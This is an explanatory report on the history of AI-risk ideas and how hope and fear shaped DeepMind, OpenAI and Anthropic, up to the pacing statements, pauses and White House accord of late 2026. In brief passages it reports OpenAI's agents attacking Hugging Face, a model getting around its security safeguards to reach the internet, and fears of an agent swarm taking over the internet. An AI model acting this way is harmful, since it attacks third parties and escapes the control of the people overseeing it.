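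Gebru and Torres call the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". They argue that the promise of utopia attracts money, while the threat of apocalypse lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity even as they release unsafe products, exploit workers, use enormous amounts of energy and avoid responsibility for the results. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* also traces AI's boosters and doomers to common origins, and reports that Andreessen described himself for a while as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

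Torres, who once held these beliefs, now openly opposes them. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres about the purpose of a new podcast. Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", then admitted that this was too grandiose. Torres explained that the world is full of bizarre ideologies, but these have power.

The theory combines claims about ancestry, membership and effects, and the evidence for each differs. The claim about ancestry is partly right. The first singularitarians came from the Extropians, and Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. But Good described the intelligence explosion long before the Extropians existed, and he presented it as a consequence of what machines could do. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the theory leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. We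 also could not judge whether a superintelligence is dangerous from the movement's ancestry, even if that ancestry were shameful.

The claim about membership is weaker. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist, though under the TESCREAL theory he is their ally. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and criticizes Gebru and Torres for treating different philosophies as one movement. Hughes, who had himself compared singularitarians to religious believers, has joined in calling the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory.

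Defenders of the TESCREAL label can answer that people in the same movement may disagree. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* imagines a debate in which one person wants a superintelligence that uploads human minds, so that people can live forever and help it conquer the universe. Another replies that it does not matter whether humanity survives in digital form. They disagree about who should inherit the future, but both want to build it. Similarly, historians can study Christianity as one religion even though Catholics and Protestants fought wars against each other. The label is useful for this kind of history but is a poor guide to policy, because it covers both Andreessen, who thinks slowing AI is a form of murder, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development.

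Whether a warning of extinction serves AI companies depends on what the person giving it wants governments to do. A company that gives the warning and then says it alone can build AI safely may profit from it, as Gebru and Torres suggest, but a group that asks for a ban is trying to end the race. MIRI's treaty would stop companies from building general AI, which Gebru and Torres also want, though for other reasons.

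Gebru and Torres's strongest argument, which does not depend on the acronym, is that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, because they know which situations it will face. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build systems with limited, well-defined uses. Many of the alarmed could accept this argument, since they too think tests cannot show that a general AI is safe.

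### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the utopian and the dystopian forecasts for AI, without relying on religion or on where the ideas came from. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they observe that both forecasts treat AI as something like a new species that may become superintelligent. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

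Their main argument is that new methods take time to have an effect. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies must then turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings. The slowest stage limits the whole process. If a new medicine takes two years in the laboratory and eight years of trials and approval, using AI to make the laboratory work 100 times faster cuts the total only from ten years to just over eight.

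Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delays to limit the dangers. Businesses have good reasons not to put an unreliable system in charge of anything important, and in many fields the law forbids it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks. They oppose policies that keep AI in the hands of a few trusted developers, because such policies concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' judgement.

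Unlike the rapture comparison, this argument is about how technology spreads, so evidence can count for or against it. Rapid gains in AI's abilities do not refute it, because it concerns the gap between what a system can do and what people use it for. The Hugging Face break-in challenges it more directly, because OpenAI's agents attacked a business before any business had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, and that better security is part of the resilience they recommend.

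AI research may be the hardest case for them, since a company can use an AI's improvements to its own software without waiting for customers or regulators. But slow steps still matter there. If half of a research project consists of experiments that AI cannot speed up, making the other half ten times faster does not double the overall pace. If experiments take only a tenth of the time, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the project more than fivefold.

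## How did hope and fear shape the AI companies?

The idea of the singularity persuaded people who had money or knew how to build AI. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that lead the field, expected machines smarter than people to bring enormous benefits, but also feared them. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They went ahead because they thought somebody else would build dangerous AI anyway, so careful people should get there first. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 1999 for building AI before dangerous nanotechnology arrived.

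### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors would fund research on general AI. They used that year's Singularity Summit to reach Peter Thiel, who helped fund the conference. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

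According to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, and the early investors earned a 5,000 percent return. Thiel's investment also fitted his worry that the singularity would come too late.

Legg was more frightened. He gave an interview to LessWrong in 2011, a year after DeepMind was formed, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. In it he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

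Despite those odds, Legg still thought, as he had told Yudkowsky in 2008, that safety research needed a concrete design to work on, so building AI was part of learning to control it. But he also feared that large companies or governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret. Less than three years later, DeepMind belonged to one of the largest companies in the world, which alarmed the people who went on to found OpenAI.

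Hassabis still expects both great benefits and great danger. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, he said people would later realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation that could keep up with them.

### Altman's 2015 posts and the founding of OpenAI

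In 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup funder Y Combinator, wrote a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Like Yudkowsky, he thought the machine need not be evil to be dangerous, and he compared its indifference to that of people who wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had read on the subject.

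In the second part, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He thought the first superhuman machine would matter a great deal, and that ideal rules would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He also suggested that self-improving software should require human intervention before each round of improvement. He wrote that superhuman machines might solve many of humanity's problems, but he did not consider this the default outcome.

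The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei ("especially Dario") and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, the institute that the first singularitarians had founded. So the future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing the danger with the head of MIRI before either company existed.

Altman soon decided to build the technology himself. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men and several researchers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, though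 only if OpenAI agreed that the project was careful enough.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but what happened at the Summit supports his claim about DeepMind. The evidence for his claim about OpenAI is mainly his own statement, though his 2015 posts show that he was close to Yudkowsky's circle.

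### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. One of its first large investors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research and had once owned about 1 percent of DeepMind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for his hope. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he trained as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medicine. He soon saw the dangers and wondered whether to work on AI at all. He concluded that the chance of disaster depends on how people build it.

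Amodei wanted Anthropic to make other AI companies more careful, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". In his example, a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also wrote in September that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, which is close to that argument.

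Companies have copied one another's safety measures. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that such practices help companies recruit, though he suspects that some candidates praise them because they want the job. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others do the same. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

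### Does a careful company make the race safer?

The founders' argument holds only if the company is careful, has a good chance of winning, and does not make everyone else much more reckless by entering.

Suppose a careless company would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence first, and a careful one would have a 20 percent chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 25 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds five percentage points to each figure, the risk returns to 30 percent. If a second careful company enters and adds another five points to everyone's risk, and all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk rises to about 33 percent. The founders could together make the world more dangerous even if each honestly believed that his company was safer than its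 rivals.

The companies' history fits this worry. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Musk, who helped start OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Perhaps each new company was more careful than the last, but founders who wrongly believed they were more careful would have been persuaded by the same argument.

The claim that someone else would build AI anyway has better support. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By 2026, American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and led Chinese models by six to twelve months at most. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic, takes these figures from Amodei's sequel. If they are right, one company quitting today would delay superintelligence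 by months. But the claim became truer as more people acted on it, so the figures don't show that DeepMind's founders would have changed little by staying out in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying.

### From January to September 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Its title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. Quartz quotes Amodei's claim that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether we are mature enough to use it. In Quartz's view, the essay also served to position Anthropic.

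In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now continue unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the founders' reasoning, because a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. But it weakens the promise in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

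Employees of leading AI companies then asked for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The White House was planning to vet the most powerful models before release, and Hassabis had proposed a body to set standards for testing them.

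Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, so he knew people at both companies. His statement is evidence that private fears matched public ones, at least among his colleagues.

Amodei took up the employees' phrase a few days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

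Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and pause near the end, this depends on companies being able to stop in time.

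International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and that Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei later welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his own.

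OpenAI went further than a promise that month and paused the training of its most powerful models after one of them got around its security safeguards and gained access to the internet. It had already paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. But by late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which Mowshowitz mentions among the week's news in *AI #196*.

### Two statements on one day

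On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from vast amounts of data, until at least January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no security incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Smaller research projects continued.

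Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In Worley's example, the first design takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, so an unlimited number of designs fits into two years. If a company must wait three months after each model before starting the next, it has only two models ready to use after two years and can never produce more than four a year. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 a year. In practice, a company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the rule would slow it less than in this example.

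There is some independent evidence for the loop that Amodei wants to slow. METR, which had staff inside Anthropic from August to October, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that the use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of these events, points out that METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

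Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This was a change of emphasis for Altman, who had written 17 months earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* that society would adapt. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

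OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The figure depends on the test text and how a company divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. Tech Trenches notes that the statement names no threshold, date or enforcement body.

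Some people inside the companies may hope for a future in which humans do not keep control. Lotz relays an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, who leads the company, disputed the report and rejected the idea. If the report is right, some of his employees share Moravec's acceptance of machine successors, while Amodei fears losing control of them.

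### Money for politics

Companies and investors also spent money to influence AI laws. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

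Brockman helped fund the campaign against state rules about fifteen months before he signed OpenAI's call for limits. He could believe in the danger and still oppose those rules if he prefers common industry standards to state laws. The November statement leaves the government's role unclear.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. In October 2026 a draft bill that it had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have replaced some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead promised to revise this part after the leak, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic had been promoting the bill in private, which weakens the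 economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while people are debating AI in public.

### What is a pause evidence of?

Essays and open letters are weak evidence of fear because people give up little by writing or signing them. Pauses and resignations require more sacrifice, but people may have several reasons for them.

| Action | What it cost | Other possible reasons |
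|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | His job and, according to NDTV, shares that had not yet vested | Disagreement with his employer |
| Calls for a slower pace | Some uneasy customers | Influence over new laws, and a better reputation |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training time on its best models | A security failure that could bring lawsuits and regulation |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Almost half of a three-month lead | Protection against theft, or a project that was late anyway |
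| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 15 percent of a three-month lead | A better case for binding its rivals by law |

Coxon's resignation is the clearest case. He left about two months before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, which made nearly all of its 5,300 employees millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. But he was one person, and those who stayed may have been less frightened or may have thought they could do more good inside the company.

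OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that talk of a slower pace also worried some of the startups that depend on Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet a company whose model has just broken out of its controls has good reason to stop, whether its managers fear human extinction or legal liability.

Tech Trenches gives two reasons to doubt that Anthropic's delay is better evidence of fear, even though no incident forced it. First, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how much of the delay was deliberate. Second, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from thieves. The delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors can lead to legal trouble. But fear of theft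 is different from fear of extinction, because a stolen model would be a large commercial loss as well as a possible danger.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The company kept releasing models, one ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

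Critics see this as a sign that the fear is false or useful. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Sacks argued that if Amodei truly believes AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Karpf's argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) does not depend on Amodei's motives. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that a company leading that competition should not decide how fast everyone develops AI.

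Sacks's argument overlooks the reasoning behind the company's founding. Someone who fears AI and thinks others will build it anyway can sincerely decide to build it too. Amodei also believes people can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. But this reasoning makes his beliefs hard to test, because a frightened founder and an ambitious one would both keep building, and both might welcome rules that slowed their rivals.

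They would be more likely to act differently when being cautious means falling behind competitors. Google has released four new frontier models since the middle of October, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if Anthropic's security and alignment are not good enough by January. If Anthropic waits longer while Google pulls ahead, and outside evaluators confirm that Anthropic could have started, it will be much harder to explain the fear as marketing.
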